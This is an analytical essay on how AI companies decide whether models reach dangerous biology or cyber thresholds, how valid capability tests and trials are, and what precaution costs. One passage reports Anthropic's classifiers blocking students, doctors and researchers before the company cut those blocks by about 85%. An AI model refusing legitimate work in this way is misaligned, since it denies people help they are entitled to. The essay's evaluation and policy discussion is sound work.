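On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level of its cyber scale, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

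"Cannot rule out" corresponds to an upper bound above the dangerous level, and naming the model Critical corresponds to a lower bound above it. This is only a loose comparison, because OpenAI's judgement did not rest on a single success rate. More importantly, OpenAI began to act at the "cannot rule out" stage. Waiting until it was sure would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

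Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had treated the same way, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

The CB-1 half of this judgement is a precaution. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats its models as if they do. It applies the matching safeguards, including classifiers that block requests in real time, checks on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. In 2025, Anthropic likewise released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous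 help with weapons. Anthropic argues that a model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less once such safeguards are in place.

That argument works for CB-1 but not for CB-2, where deciding that a model is below the threshold means Anthropic need not do more. That decision needs evidence that comes closer to ruling the danger out. The evidence is mainly observed weaknesses and comparisons with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, so any mistake about that model would carry over to Opus 5.5.

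Zvi raised a similar doubt about Opus 5, to which Anthropic had applied lighter biological safeguards than to Claude Fable 5. In his review *Claude Opus 5*, he notes that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and asks why Fable would need stronger classifiers if Opus 5 does not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. These are weaknesses in an agent working alone, but the actor in CB-2 is a well-resourced team, which could tell the model to stop checking and keep the plan simple. An evaluator could test whether this helps by having expert users give the model those instructions and counting critical failures again.

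Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, although Opus 5.5 has the same classification as Opus 5. This was a sensible response to doubt, and it shows that a developer can choose different safeguards for models with the same classification.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 through an interface for ten business days, using five tasks. It was trying only to learn how the model might affect AI research, so this outside testing did not settle the biological question. METR also states that it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

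### Why passing an easy test proves little

The researcher Luca Righetti argued in 2024 that dangerous-capability tests are mostly useful for ruling out danger. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the test left out most of what makes the harm difficult to cause.

Suppose an AI company's model does well on hard biology questions. Critics can reply that answering questions is not the same as planning laboratory work, so the company tests whether the model can find faults in a procedure. If a later model passes that test too, critics can point out that a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the hand skills to follow the advice. The company then runs a laboratory study, and someone objects that the tasks were too simple. Each objection is reasonable, and each calls for a harder test that does not yet exist.

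Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every test then available, while decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify expensive action. Much of this has happened. Models now beat experts on virology questions and troubleshooting, and people still dispute what that means for a novice in a laboratory.

His solution was to agree in advance what result would justify costly measures. His example was a randomised trial in which non-experts would attempt a complete and relatively safe project over about three months, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and a basic laboratory, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the techniques alone.

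In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many AI evaluations, called for similarly demanding tests. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts, take days or more and include the hardest parts of the threat, so that a high score would be compelling evidence of danger. It also preferred graded scores to pass or fail, although graded scores alone can't show how often a system finishes the whole job.

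The half of Righetti's argument that treats failure on an easy test as reassuring is weak, because it holds only if the harm requires the tested ability and the evaluator has brought out whatever ability the model has. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that these conditions are met. A model that fails to explain a faulty procedure may do better with a search tool, and a skilled user may not need the explanation.

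The other half has held up well, but a realistic trial can still be inconclusive. Hong and colleagues ran a trial close to his design, but too few people completed the core tasks to rule much in or out.

Even when a result is clear, people need to agree on what it means. Righetti asked whether a 5% success rate would be enough to justify drastic action or whether it should take 50%. The answer depends partly on how many people would try. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%. But if people with only the internet also succeeded 5% of the time, restricting the model would remove little of that danger, and controlling materials or equipment might be a better response.

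### The price of hard tests and of precaution

A trial like Righetti's would need about 700 participants to detect a doubling of the completion rate that Hong and colleagues reported. At $50,000 per participant, it would cost $35 million, not counting staff and buildings. That is seven times the top of the range Open Philanthropy expected for its evaluation grants, which was $200,000 to $5 million.

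Precaution has drawbacks too, because classifiers that block dangerous biology also block students, doctors and researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to reduce such false alarms, which cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept blocking fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. If nearly all of the conversations it stopped blocking were harmless, the earlier safeguards had obstructed many legitimate users for little extra protection.

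Delaying training is a more drastic measure. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision, and that chief executive Dario Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

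Such choices are now largely voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's delay shows that a company may still slow down without such a commitment, but competitors, investors and the public can't count on it doing so next time.

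A company does not need 95% confidence that a model is dangerous before it adds a safeguard. If q is the probability that the model is as dangerous as feared, r the share of the harm that the safeguard would prevent, H the expected harm and C the cost of the safeguard, then the safeguard is worth having when

$$q > \frac{C}{rH}$$

In the invented five-stage example, H was about $2.3 billion. A classifier that costs $50 million and prevents half of the harm would be worthwhile if the chance that the model is that dangerous exceeded about 4%. Withholding the model might prevent nearly all of the harm but cost $1 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded about 44%.

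Hard tests are most valuable for the second kind of decision. A $35 million trial is worth paying for if it could prevent a mistaken $1 billion withdrawal or a release that causes far more damage, but not if the company would keep the classifier whatever the result. Such trials take months, so the company would have to start well before it faces that choice, using the models it already has. It would also have to publish in advance the completion rate that would lead it to withhold the next model.
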